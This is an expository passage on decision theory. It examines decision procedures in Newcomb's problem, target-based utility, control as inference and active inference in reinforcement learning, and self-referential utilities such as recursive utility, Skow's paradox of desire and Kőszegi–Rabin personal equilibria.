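In these disputes, a decision problem is a set of beliefs and options at one moment. Some recent online work on decision theory starts instead from a *decision procedure*, a rule that takes beliefs and options and returns an act. A decision problem is then a process that runs a procedure, possibly more than once, and produces a world. For example, in Newcomb's problem the predictor can run the agent's procedure to decide whether to fill the box, and the agent then runs it to choose.

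With this definition, one can check whether a problem is *calibrated* for a procedure, meaning that the probabilities it gives the agent match what happens when agents with that procedure are in it. Fisher's smoking problem fails the check for a causal procedure. If everyone in it followed causal decision theory and enjoyed smoking, they would all smoke, whichever version of the gene they had. Their probability of cancer given smoking would be

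$$0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.01=0.067$$

and not Jeffrey's 0.093, and smoking would no longer be evidence of the bad version. It seems unfair to judge a procedure by its choice in a situation that its own users could never be in. Newcomb's problem passes the check, because a predictor can respond to any procedure.

If we then rank procedures by their average results, taking one box ranks highest. A defender of taking both can reply that this ranks procedures rather than acts, and that the best procedure to have before the prediction needn't recommend the best act after it, just as a disposition worth cultivating may lead to an irrational act. Some supporters of the new definition think this reply separates the choice of procedure from the choice of act too sharply, because an agent's decisions at different times are supposed to serve the same purposes, and good advice shouldn't make them conflict.

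The choice of standard matters even more if the large box is transparent too. Suppose the predictor fills it only when it expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small box behind. Once she sees the million, the probability that the box is full is 1 whichever act she chooses, so taking the extra \$1,000 is the better act under both evidential and causal decision theory. Yet with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, people who would leave the small box average about \$990,000, while people who would take both average about \$11,000. To follow the procedure that earns more on average, she must leave the \$1,000 behind even though the million is already in front of her and her choice can no longer remove it.

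## Treating the goal as an event to be conditioned on

The two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about which probabilities should weight the outcomes, but both take the utilities from outside probability theory. Several writers have tried to avoid utilities by adding a proposition such as "the agent succeeds" to the probability model. They then either choose the act that makes the proposition most probable or assume that it is true and infer the act. If this worked, Jaynes's robot could choose for itself, because it would need to remember only plausibilities.

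### The probability of meeting a target

Suppose an agent wants her outcome to reach some target, but she isn't sure what the target is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that choosing the act most likely to reach the target is the same as maximizing expected utility. Let $X$ be the outcome of an act and $T$ the target, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that the target is no higher than $x$. Statisticians call $F$ the target's cumulative distribution function. If the target is independent of the outcome, then

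$$P(X\ge T)=\sum_x P(X=x)\,P(T\le x\mid X=x)=\sum_x P(X=x)\,F(x)$$

The last sum is an expected utility with $F$ as the utility function. Conversely, if there is a best and a worst outcome, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0, because the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary. A continuous utility function then rises from 0 to 1 as the outcomes improve, so it is the cumulative distribution function of some uncertain target.

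The table shows the probability of meeting three different targets with a sure 50 and with an even chance of 0 or 100.

| Target | Sure 50 | Even chance of 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anywhere from 0 to 100, uniformly** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Exactly 40** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Exactly 60** | 0 | 0.5 |

With the uniform target, $F(x)=x/100$, so the agent maximizes expected money and is indifferent between the sure 50 and the gamble. With a target of 40 she should take the sure 50, and with a target of 60 she should gamble, since 50 would fall short. The outcome probabilities are the same in every row.

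The warehouse manager who gave the middling outcome a utility of 0.9 also chooses as if her target were the middling outcome with probability 0.9 and the good one with probability 0.1. Gamble C meets that target with probability 0.84 and gamble A with probability 0.77, the same as their expected utilities.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved the same equivalence for Savage's axioms. If someone obeys those axioms, an observer can't tell from her choices whether she is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. Bordley and LiCalzi concluded that which description to use is a matter of convenience.

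Their description offers a new account of risk aversion. A risk-averse person's utility function rises steeply at first and then flattens, which in target terms means that low targets are the most probable. Castagnoli and Li Calzi wrote that such a person believes in Murphy's Law, because she expects the target's worst outcomes. But it is hard to see what this belief is about, since someone who refuses to gamble with her savings needn't have any opinion about a target, and there may be no evidence that would change her mind about one. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggested that the target might be what the agent would get by not gambling, a minimum that she knows only roughly, or the prize that a person in her position could fairly expect. They admitted that none of these fully convinced them.

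Sometimes there is a real target. A firm may not know exactly what its customers require, and then $F$ is an ordinary probability that market research can refine. The value judgement is that only meeting the requirement matters, so missing it narrowly is as bad as missing it by a long way.

Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an academic department whose members all want it to rank in the top five nationally. They may still disagree about how many publications that takes, and evidence can help them agree. If each member instead wants to promote their own reputation, they have different targets, and no evidence about rankings will reconcile them. The members' utility functions could look the same in both cases. Bordley and LiCalzi hoped that talking about targets would turn many disputes about values into disputes about probabilities, but this can only work when the members share a target.

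Could ignorance supply the distribution of the target? Suppose the agent knows only that her target is between £1 and £10,000, and she adopts the Jeffreys prior, with a density proportional to $1/t$. Then

$$F(x)=\frac{\ln x}{\ln 10{,}000}$$

This is Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, on which £100 is worth half as much as £10,000. Ignorance alone does not determine an attitude to risk, because the weaker form of scale invariance that Castagnoli and Li Calzi used allows any power of $t$ as the density, and so allows the square root as a utility function too. The Kelly bettor and the gambler who staked 38 per cent of her capital would then be equally ignorant of the target's scale. The argument also assumes that there is a target.

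The equivalence also fails for a utility function without an upper limit, because no probability distribution matches it, although Castagnoli and Li Calzi pointed out that any realistic set of prizes is bounded. It also requires the target to be independent of the returns being compared. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be high or low, and an investor needs a return of 8 per cent if it is high and 3 per cent if it is low. One portfolio returns 10 per cent under high inflation and 4 per cent under low inflation, and another does the reverse. Every utility function for nominal returns ranks them equally, but the first is certain to meet the target and the second meets it only half the time. Measuring returns after inflation can solve this problem if inflation is the only link between the target and the portfolios. Because the equivalence requires independence, *Benchmarking real-valued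 acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treated expected utility as a special case of choosing by targets.

Outcomes with several attributes cause a different problem. Someone who needs transport may be fully satisfied with either a car or a bicycle and gain nothing from having both. If her utility were a joint cumulative distribution function, the probability that her target included both would be

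$$U(\text{both})-U(\text{car})-U(\text{bicycle})+U(\text{neither})=1-1-1+0=-1$$

which is impossible. One can instead define success as getting at least one of them. But according to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, some utility functions of several attributes don't fit even this more flexible kind of target.

### Conditioning on success

A similar idea is popular in reinforcement learning, the branch of engineering that builds systems which learn to act by maximizing a numerical reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviewed the approach, which goes by the name *control as inference*. It starts with an ordinary probability model of how states and acts lead to further states. It then adds an event at each step, which Levine called "optimality" and which we can call success, with probability

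$$P(\text{success}\mid s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Rewards have to be zero or negative, since otherwise this probability would exceed 1, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures that. The exponential is useful because the probability of succeeding at every step is a product, and multiplying exponentials adds the rewards. If every act has a certain result and all plans are equally probable beforehand, the most probable plan given success at every step is the one with the highest total reward.

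When results are uncertain, the method has a surprising consequence. For a single decision, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(a\mid\text{success})\propto P(a)\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,e^{r(s,a)}$$

If the acts are equally probable beforehand, this ranks them by the average of the exponential of the reward. A sure reward of −1 scores $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. An even chance of 0 or −4 scores

$$\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-4}\right)\approx0.51$$

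The gamble wins, although its average reward is −2.

Success has the same probability as reaching a random target whose cumulative distribution function is $e^r$, so conditioning on success is the same as maximizing expected utility with $e^r$ as the utility. This function is almost flat for bad outcomes, so it hardly matters how bad they are. In the first table for the batch, shipping a bad batch had a utility of −12 and scrapping a good one had a utility of −2. With these as rewards, after one defective widget the probability of success is about 0.83 for accepting and 0.28 for rejecting. The robot would keep accepting until the probability of a bad batch reached 0.46, whereas maximizing expected utility with the original numbers sets the threshold at 1/7.

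The unit of reward also starts to matter. If we divide both the sure reward and the gamble's rewards by ten, the sure reward scores 0.90 and the gamble 0.84, which reverses their order. Dividing all losses by ten doesn't change which act has the smallest expected loss.

### The variational correction

Levine argued that the risk-seeking arises because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of events in the world as well as those of acts. Given that the agent gambled and succeeded, the probability that the gamble paid 0 is 0.98 instead of 0.5, so the calculation treats the agent as if it could influence the coin.

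To correct this, Levine looked for a distribution $q(a)$ over acts while holding the coin's probabilities fixed. The aim is to bring the joint distribution of acts and results as close as possible to the posterior given success. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average under the first distribution of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. It is zero only when they are identical. Because the coin has the same probabilities in both, its terms cancel, which leaves

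$$D=\sum_a q(a)\left[\ln\frac{q(a)}{P(a)}-E(r\mid a)\right]+\text{constant}$$

This is smallest when

$$q(a)\propto P(a)\,e^{E(r\mid a)}$$

The average is now inside the exponential, so acts with equal prior probabilities rank by their average reward. The sure reward of −1 still scores 0.37, while the gamble scores $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The corrected probabilities are 0.73 for the sure reward and 0.27 for the gamble.

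This correction gives the answer most people want, but it doesn't follow from the rules of probability. By the definition of success, the gamble is more likely to succeed. That remains true even if we know the agent can't influence the coin, because the gamble's interventional probability of success is also 0.51. The correction replaces the average of $e^r$ with the average of $r$, which amounts to choosing Jaynes's final step, with rewards in place of losses. Levine conceded that it was "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" to depart from the convenient framework of probabilistic models.

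A different definition of success makes the correction unnecessary. If every reward $r$ lies between −4 and 0, the probability of success can be defined as $1+r/4$. The sure −1 then succeeds with probability 0.75 and the gamble with probability 0.5. Ordinary conditioning then ranks acts by average reward, but the probability of succeeding at every step no longer depends only on the total reward. The ranking therefore depends on the rule for converting rewards into probabilities of success, which Bayes' theorem does not determine.

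### From a distribution over acts to a choice

The formulas also contain a prior over acts, $P(a)$. Levine made it uniform and noted that this loses no generality, because one can include any other prior in the rewards. For example, making one act nine times as probable as another beforehand has the same effect as adding $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, to its reward. So $P(a)$ can contain value judgements that are harder to see than those in the rewards. Even a uniform prior depends on how one lists the acts. If the list includes three equivalent ways to take the gamble, the corrected method gives gambling a total probability of 0.52.

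Spohn and Levi objected to including an agent's probabilities for its own acts in a decision model. Here those probabilities needn't be forecasts, but this makes it less clear how the agent should act on a posterior of 0.73 for the sure reward. It could always take the most probable act or draw an act at random with these probabilities. Drawing at random lowers the average reward from −1 to about −1.27.

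When $P(a)$ is uniform, the corrected method maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the acts, which is larger when the agent spreads its probability more evenly over them. This is useful in reinforcement learning because it makes the system try different acts. But an agent that already knows the odds of the gamble has nothing to learn from trying it. How much the agent randomizes also depends on the unit of reward, since multiplying the rewards by ten raises the probability of the sure reward from 0.73 to more than 0.9999.

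Varied behaviour isn't always good exploration either. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of states with a reward at the end that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The system can find out which it is by going there once. Each step carries a small penalty, and the system can leave at any point without penalty. The best plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way. But a system that conditions on $e^r$ leaves with probability 1/2 at every step, so if the chain takes 20 steps, it will need about a million attempts on average to reach the end.

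Tarbouriech and colleagues objected that the "posteriors" in control as inference are not the probabilities that acts are optimal, because they leave out the system's uncertainty about its environment. They defined the correct quantity as the probability that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given act there. A system that chooses acts with this probability takes two attempts on average to reach the end of the chain, while the Bayes-optimal policy goes there on the first attempt.

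The probability that an act is best is also not enough to settle a single decision, because it doesn't account for how much better the act is than the alternatives. After one widget is found defective, accepting the batch is the best act with probability 5/6, but rejecting it has the higher expected utility.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls control as inference "computation, not statistical inference", which seems right. The approach's practical advantage is that programmers can use methods for approximating posteriors to find good policies. They can also use the same model to infer rewards from observed behaviour. But before they can use it to choose an act, someone still has to supply the rewards through the definition of success.

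### Preferences as predictions

*Active inference* represents the goal in a prior over observations instead of defining a separate success event. It began as a theory of the brain, in which perception and action both reduce *free energy*, a measure of how badly an organism's model accounts for its observations. To explain why the organism seeks food instead of just predicting hunger accurately, the theory assumes the organism has a prior that makes favourable observations probable. The organism then acts to make its observations match this prior.

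Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) formally compared the two approaches in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. They noted that inferring states and acts from observations won't by itself lead to useful behaviour, so both approaches must add something that favours valuable states. This is the probability of success given a state and an act in control as inference, and the prior over observations in active inference.

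Supporters present this as an advantage. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that the approach needs no explicit reward function, because the model includes preferred future observations. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that it avoids a separate stage of reward design and combines goals and exploration in one objective. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) claims that this objective unites Bayesian decision theory with the theory of designing informative experiments.

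The objective is *expected free energy*, which an agent calculates for each plan $\pi$. If the agent can observe states directly and already knows how its acts change them, only one term remains:

$$G(\pi)=\sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\ln\frac{Q(s\mid\pi)}{P^*(s)}$$

Here $Q$ is the agent's forecast of the state under the plan, and $P^*$ is its preference distribution. Plans with smaller $G$ are more probable. To convert rewards into preferences, we can set $P^*(s)$ proportional to $e^{r(s)}$. Then $G$ equals a constant minus the expected reward minus the entropy of the forecast.

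The entropy term makes this more than a change of notation. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, −1 and −4. The preference distribution gives them probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A plan certain to bring the best outcome has a $G$ of about 0.33. A lottery with exactly the preferred probabilities has a $G$ of zero, so minimizing $G$ favours the lottery, even though the sure outcome stochastically dominates it. An agent that minimizes $G$ tries to match the preferred distribution, so it treats certainty of the best outcome as a deviation. The effect becomes negligible if $P^*$ puts nearly all its probability on the best outcome, but then the designer must decide how concentrated to make it.

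*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested how much the choice of $P^*$ matters. Simulated agents had to learn to move from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite one. Some had "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on the goal, while others had "soft" preferences that spread it over several squares. Some also had a different preference distribution for each step, which marked out a route.

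The four kinds of agent differed only in their preferences. All the agents with hard preferences and a marked route reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Among agents without a marked route, success fell sharply around the fiftieth episode but recovered quickly, and at least 60 per cent of them succeeded in most episodes after that. These agents eventually discovered all six shortest paths, while those with a marked route learned less about the grid.

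Torresan and colleagues wrote that designers must specify the preference distribution in advance, because active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do. They also observed that, in standard reinforcement learning tasks, researchers often treat the reward signal as the desired observation. When they do, the preference distribution plays the role of the reward function.

The agents also needed a rule for choosing a move from the probabilities of plans. Torresan and colleagues had them add up the probabilities of all plans that began with each move and choose the move with the highest total. Some agents rated plans that missed the goal as more probable than plans that reached it, but this rule usually still led them to the goal. Following the single most probable plan could have made them miss it.

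Exploration is the part of active inference that is hardest to dismiss as renaming. When an agent can't observe states directly, expected free energy includes a bonus for information about them. Millidge and colleagues found no such term in control as inference, which explores only by randomizing. But an agent that maximizes expected utility already values information that might change its decision. When the robot's probability for a bad batch was 0.3, with losses of 10 and 1, one more test added no expected utility. The information bonus for that test is still about 0.016 units, because the test would slightly reduce uncertainty about the batch. Someone may well want an agent to seek such information, but that is a further preference. The addition is explicit in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), which derives the objective only after adding "epistemic"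 priors to the model alongside the preference prior.

Putting preferences among the predictions also has a drawback. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes active inference agents as having a biased model that mixes what is likely with what is desirable, whereas control as inference keeps an accurate model and conditions it on high reward. Jaynes warned against this kind of mixing, which led the inspector who dreaded bad batches to the wrong decision. Torresan and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the forecast $Q$ and the preference $P^*$ separate. $P^*$ then lists how desirable the states are, as numbers that add up to 1, and doesn't predict anything.

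*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) denies that this separation is a deep feature of active inference. It treats the preference distribution as the agent's own predictive model, averaged over the acts the agent might take. This is more radical because the agent would have no separate preferences and would seek whatever it generally expects to happen to it. That may suit an animal whose expectations evolved to match the conditions it needs to survive. But a person who has always been poor may correctly predict that she will stay poor, and this prediction gives her no reason to turn down money.

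## When an outcome's value depends on how much the agent will value it

In the sixth step of Jaynes's procedure, the robot assigns a loss to each act in each state of nature. This assumes that the losses can be specified before the calculation starts. A factory can do that for a bad batch, but it is harder for a woman deciding whether to train as a violinist, because much of the career's value to her depends on whether she comes to care about it. If she does, she will practise gladly and play well; otherwise, she will spend years at work that bores her. The outcome's value depends on her *future utility*, the utility she will later assign to it.

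We can write this as

$$U_{\text{now}}=F(U_{\text{later}})$$

where $F$ is the rule that connects the two. There is nothing circular about this equation. Her later attitude is a fact about the future, like the demand for violinists, and she can have a probability for it. The circle closes only if she also expects her later utility to equal her present one, so that $U=F(U)$. A number that satisfies this equation is a *self-consistent value*, or fixed point. Some rules have one such number, some have several and some have none.

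*An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* makes a related criticism of Jaynes. According to its abstract, a person can decide to change herself to suit the conditions or to change the conditions to suit what she wants, and Jaynes's theory covers only the first kind of decision. The adapted algorithm also covers the second kind, but it still needs a loss for every act and final state, so someone must solve $U=F(U)$ before using it.

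### The linear case

Suppose the career has a value of $a$ whatever she comes to think of it, and each unit of future utility adds another $k$ units:

$$U=a+kU$$

If $k$ isn't 1, the only solution is $U=a/(1-k)$. One way to look for it is to guess a value, substitute it into the right-hand side, and keep substituting each result back in. The table shows the results for $a=3$ and a first guess of 0.

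| $k$ | Solution | Successive values |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 6 | 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625, … |
| **1** | none | 3, 6, 9, 12, … |
| **2** | −3 | 3, 9, 21, 45, … |
| **−2** | 1 | 3, −3, 9, −15, … |

Each substitution multiplies the distance from the solution by $k$, so the method works only when $k$ is between −1 and 1. When $k=1$, there is no solution unless $a=0$, in which case every number is a solution.

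When $k=2$, solving the equation and substituting repeatedly can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the alternative to the career is worth 4. An agent who solves the equation gets −3 for the career and turns it down, while an agent who keeps substituting gets ever larger numbers and accepts. The first agent has the only self-consistent value, but if the career improves so that $a$ rises from 3 to 4, that value falls from −3 to −4. It is therefore hard to believe that it measures how good the career is.

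### A chain of future utilities

An outcome such as a career lasts for years, and her utility next year may depend in turn on her utility the year after. Let $u(t)$ be what year $t$ contributes by itself and $\beta$ the weight she gives to the following year's utility:

$$U(t)=u(t)+\beta\,U(t+1)$$

Suppose every year contributes 1 and $\beta=0.9$. If $U$ is the same every year, this is the linear case with $a=1$ and $k=0.9$, and the answer is 10. But the equation doesn't require $U$ to stay the same. For any constant $C$, it also holds for

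$$U(t)=10+C\left(\tfrac{10}{9}\right)^t$$

because multiplying next year's last term by 0.9 gives this year's.

| $C$ | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 9 | 7.1 | −184 |
| **0** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **1** | 11 | 12.9 | 204 |

The career itself contributes 1 a year in every row. In the last row, she values it at 11 today because she will value it at 11.11 next year, and so on forever, but no year brings the extra benefit. In a speculative bubble, each buyer likewise pays more than the asset's earnings justify because the next buyer will pay even more.

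To choose a row, she needs a *boundary condition*, a fact about the far end of the chain. If she will retire after 20 years and the career will then be worth nothing to her, $U(20)=0$ and today's utility is about 8.8. If there is no last year, she can require $U$ to stay within some limits, which forces $C$ to be 0, so today's utility is 10. This requirement is sensible for a career that contributes 1 a year, but it gives a single answer only because $\beta$ is less than 1. With $\beta=1$, her utility has to fall by 1 every year, so no solution stays within limits. With $\beta=1.1$, every solution stays within limits, so the requirement doesn't help her choose among them.

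An agent who works backwards can easily miss the other solutions. If she guesses that her utility in year 50 will be 100 and substitutes back to the present, she gets about 10.5, and almost any other guess also gives a figure close to 10. She would reach another row only if her guess grew as the last year moved further away.

Economists study more complicated equations of this kind under the name *recursive utility*. In these models, today's utility combines today's consumption with a figure for tomorrow's utility that allows for risk. For one widely used family, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities* (2017) proves a convenient result. If repeated substitution converges, its limit is a solution and there is no other in the class of functions considered. This isn't true of equations in general. In

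$$U=1.6+\frac{U^2}{10}$$

a first guess of 0 leads to 2, but 8 is also a solution. Substitution finds 8 only from a guess of exactly 8 or −8, and a guess of 9 leads to ever larger numbers.

The same feature appears in a published economic model in which disasters occasionally reduce consumption growth and arrive at a rate that varies over time. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) shows that this model has two solutions at the parameter values its creators used. Repeated substitution leads to one solution, the other, or neither, depending on the first guess. Any upper limit on the rate of disasters, however high, leaves only one solution. The number of solutions therefore depends on whether the rate has a limit, which would be hard to tell from any data if the limit were enormous.

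Later work usually proves that a solution is unique within a stated class. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) proves this for the best attainable utility. In the table above, 10 is the only bounded solution, although the other rows satisfy the same equation. When consumption has no upper limit, the usual methods may not apply. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that an earlier fixed-point argument fails in the function space it considers.

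### A career with two consistent values

Boundedness doesn't help with this invented example. A career is worth 10 to the agent if she comes to value it above 5, and 0 otherwise. The alternative is worth 4 either way.

The career is worth 10 if she will value it at 10, since that is above 5, and worth 0 if she will value it at 0, since that isn't. These are the only self-consistent values. Repeated substitution gives no reason to prefer either, because it leads to 10 from any guess above 5 and to 0 from every other guess.

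Suppose she has a probability for everything else about the career, including the pay, the hours and the colleagues, and is sure to end up valuing it at either 10 or 0. The rules of probability then require her chances of those two values to add up to 1. If $q$ is the chance of 10, the career has an expected utility of $10q$, which is more than the alternative's 4 when $q$ is above 0.4. She should therefore take the alternative if $q=0.3$ and the career if $q=0.5$. The equation and her other probabilities need not determine $q$, and without it her problem is *underspecified*, meaning that the stated inputs fit more than one answer.

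$q$ can be an input to the calculation, just as the chance of a bad batch was. But the robot had a reason for 1/11 in the batch problem, and describing the career by the rule and its two solutions gives no comparable reason for a value of $q$. The person choosing may also find that $q$ depends on how she makes the choice, much as the man in Damascus found that Death's location depended on his expected journey.

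The problem must also state which utility the threshold applies to. If $q=0.45$, the career has an expected utility of 4.5, which is below 5. This doesn't make it worth 0, because the rule concerns how she will value the career later, when she knows how it has turned out. If the rule concerned her expected utility at the moment of choice, the career would be certain to be worth 0, which contradicts $q=0.45$. Only $q=0$ and $q=1$ would then be consistent. Doubling every utility in an ordinary decision problem doesn't change the decision, but here she would also have to double the threshold from 5 to 10.

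Under the reverse rule, the career is worth 10 if she comes to value it at 5 or less and 0 if she values it more highly, perhaps because only someone who doesn't take it seriously can enjoy it. No value is self-consistent, because the career is worth 0 if she values it at 10 and 10 if she values it at 0. She therefore can't list the career's possible utilities, so she has none to weight by their probabilities.

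### The desire to be badly off

Philosophers met the same difficulty in theories of welfare. On one theory, *preferentism*, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Her welfare at a moment is the total intensity of her satisfied desires minus the total intensity of her frustrated ones. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers a person whose ordinary desires, for things like cold beer and salty peanuts, mostly go unsatisfied and contribute −6 to his welfare. He also has a desire of intensity 10 to be badly off, that is, to have negative welfare.

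If he satisfies that desire, his welfare is $10-6=4$, which is positive, so he hasn't satisfied it. If he fails to satisfy it, his welfare is $-10-6=-16$, which is negative, so he has satisfied it. As far as Skow knew, Fred Feldman was the first to publish this argument, in 2004.

A preferentist could reply that nobody can have such a desire. Skow shows what this would involve. Suppose someone who is eating peanuts has only two desires, one for peanuts with intensity 20 and one to be badly off with intensity 10. His welfare is 20 minus 10, or 10, so he is well off and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his craving for peanuts weakens, and once its intensity falls below 10 the contradiction returns. The preferentist would have to say that his desire to be badly off disappears at that moment, even if he notices no change except in his appetite. The preferentist would also have to rule out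 some pairs of people. If Ann's only desire is that Bob be well off, and Bob's only desire is that Ann be badly off, no assignment of welfare to them is consistent.

Skow's own solution lets satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. In the simplest version, welfare runs from $-M$ to $M$, and the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree $-W/M$ when welfare is $W$. Then

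$$W=-6-\frac{10}{M}W$$

With $M=20$, this gives $W=-4$. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the −6 from his other desires. This is the linear case again, with $k=-1/2$.

A solution exists even if the relationship isn't a straight line. As his welfare rises, the desire to be badly off contributes less, and if its contribution changes continuously, the two sides of the equation must be equal at some level of welfare. The same reasoning applies to the reversed career rule. If the career's worth falls steadily from 10 to 0 as her future utility rises from 0 to 10, the consistent value is 5.

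Degrees of satisfaction don't help someone whose desire really has a sharp cut-off at zero. Skow accepted that his theory rules out such desires and doubted that people can tell by introspection whether they have them. His doubt is plausible for vague wishes to be miserable, but less convincing for written rules, such as a contract that pays a bonus only if a rating is below 5.

Continuity also does little to fix the original career rule, which has too many solutions. Suppose the career's worth is 0 up to a future utility of 4, then rises steadily to reach 10 at 6, and stays there. The values 0 and 10 are still consistent, and now 5 is too. But 5 is unstable, because starting with a guess of 5.1 and repeatedly substituting the result into the rule gives 5.5, then 7.5, then 10.

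Skow discussed a similar case in a footnote, in which a person's only desire is to be well off. If that desire has an intensity of 10, the person's welfare could consistently be 10 or −10. Skow called this welfare "ungrounded" and thought there might be no fact about how well off the person is. He added that anyone who ranks whole worlds by the welfare in them would need a definite figure. Someone choosing between acts needs one too, because she can't compare the career with an alternative worth 4 until she has a figure for the career.

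### Expectations and the price of shoes

In economics, *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) describes a person whose utility depends on both what she gets and how it compares with what she recently expected. A loss relative to those expectations hurts her more than a gain of the same size pleases her.

In one example, a shopper considers a pair of shoes that is worth 1 to her and priced at 1.5. Her utility depends on what she expected to do, because a gain relative to that expectation adds its size to her utility a second time, and a loss subtracts a further three times its size.

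| | Buys | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected to buy** | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Expected not to buy** | −4 | 0 |

If she expected to buy, buying brings no feeling of gain or loss. She gets shoes worth 1 for 1.5, a net of $-0.5$. Not buying feels like a gain of 1.5 from the money she keeps and a loss of 3 from the shoes she misses, a net of $-1.5$, so she buys. If she expected not to buy, buying gives her shoes worth 1 and a feeling of gain worth another 1, but she pays 1.5 and feels a loss of 4.5, a net of $-4$. Not buying leaves her at 0, so she doesn't buy.

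At a general price $p$, someone who expected to buy compares $1-p$ with $p-3$, so she buys if $p$ is at most 2. Someone who didn't expect to buy compares $2-4p$ with 0, so she stays away if $p$ is at least 0.5. For every price from 0.5 to 2, both plans are therefore self-consistent. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a *personal equilibrium*, meaning that it is the best thing to do for a person who expected to do it. Between these prices there is also a third equilibrium, in which she buys with probability

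$$\frac{2p-1}{p+1}$$

At a price of 0.8, this is 1/3. If she expects to buy with any higher probability, buying becomes the better act, so this equilibrium is as unstable as the middle value in the career case. Probability theory allows any probability of buying from 0 to 1, and self-consistency narrows these to three without determining which one is right.

Kőszegi and Rabin then add a rule that selects the *preferred* personal equilibrium, the one with the highest expected utility at the start. Buying as expected gives $1-p$ and not buying as expected gives 0, so under this rule she buys when the price is below 1. They argue that a person can make any plan that she will carry out, so she will make her favourite one. That seems reasonable for someone planning a shopping trip. But a shopper who has long taken it for granted that she will buy the shoes at 1.5 already has the expectations in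 the first row of the table, so not buying gives her −1.5 rather than the 0 in the second row.

A more basic problem for Jaynes's order of steps is that the shopper's utilities depend on her probabilities. Suppose she thinks the shoes will be free with probability $r$ and will otherwise cost more than 2. To her surprise, the price is in between. She will then pay up to $(1+r)/2$, because the more she expected to get the shoes, the more it hurts to go without them. With $r=0.2$ her limit is 0.6, and with $r=0.8$ it is 0.9. The robot could finish its inference before looking at its losses, but nobody can specify this shopper's utilities without first knowing what she believed.

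Her limit also depends on when she started to think about the purchase. If she has considered it for weeks with $r=0.2$, she won't pay 0.8. If she first thinks of buying when she sees the price of 0.8 in the shop window, both plans are consistent and she prefers the plan to buy. Kőszegi and Rabin describe their model as "underspecified" on this timing and leave it to the judgment of whoever applies the model.

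Even a unique equilibrium can be bad for the agent. Suppose the price is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. Her only consistent plan is to buy at either price, because expecting to get the shoes if they are free makes her unwilling to go without them at 0.5. With losses weighted three times as much as gains, this plan has an expected utility of 0.5. If losses count more than seven times as much, the pain of paying 0.5 after hoping to pay nothing makes her expected utility negative, and she would be better off if the shop were closed. She can't plan to stay at home while the shop is open, because she knows she would go in if the shoes were free.

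### What could settle the career choice

A selection rule like the preferred equilibrium would give the career a value of 10, so the agent should take it. A cautious rule that picks the lowest consistent value would give 0, so she should take the alternative. In this example, choosing a rule amounts to setting $q$ at 1 or 0. The argument for the preferred equilibrium also doesn't apply here, because a shopper can plan to buy shoes and then buy them, but few people can love a career just by planning to.

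She could instead put a prior on the two solutions. The principle of indifference seems to give each a probability of 1/2, which makes the career worth 5 and better than the alternative. But the values 0 and 10 aren't interchangeable as the eleven machines were. If the threshold were 7 instead of 5, the two solutions would still be 0 and 10, but she would have to become more enthusiastic to reach the higher one. It would be odd if this didn't affect its probability.

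A better source for $q$ is a model of how people come to value their work. Suppose that each year she values the career at whatever her attitude in the previous year made it worth. Her first impression then determines all her later valuations. If she thinks that impression is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5 gives $q=0.5$ and a threshold of 7 gives $q=0.3$. Evidence can now inform $q$ too. If 120 of 200 similar people who entered the career came to value it above the threshold, she has reason to put $q$ near 0.6. The model also removes the contradiction in the reversed rule, which arose from requiring her utility to agree with itself at a single time. With the delay, her utility alternates between 10 and 0 from year to year, and if she cares about all years equally, the career is worth about 5 on average. But she needs some basis for assuming the delay, which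 is a claim about psychology.

In such a model, repeated substitution also represents how people's attitudes change. If their attitudes really change by those steps, almost nobody will be in the state that an unstable solution describes. In the equation alone, repeated substitution is only a way of calculating, so a solution can be correct even if the method doesn't reach it.

The remaining option is to avoid the circularity by describing the outcomes without mentioning utility. The violinist may think that her future utility matters only because it affects how willingly she practises and how well she plays. The outcomes can then be "plays well and enjoys it", worth 10, and "practises resentfully and gives up", worth 0. She still needs a probability for each, and the career is still better only if the first has a probability above 0.4, but she can now use facts about her talent and temperament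 to estimate these probabilities.

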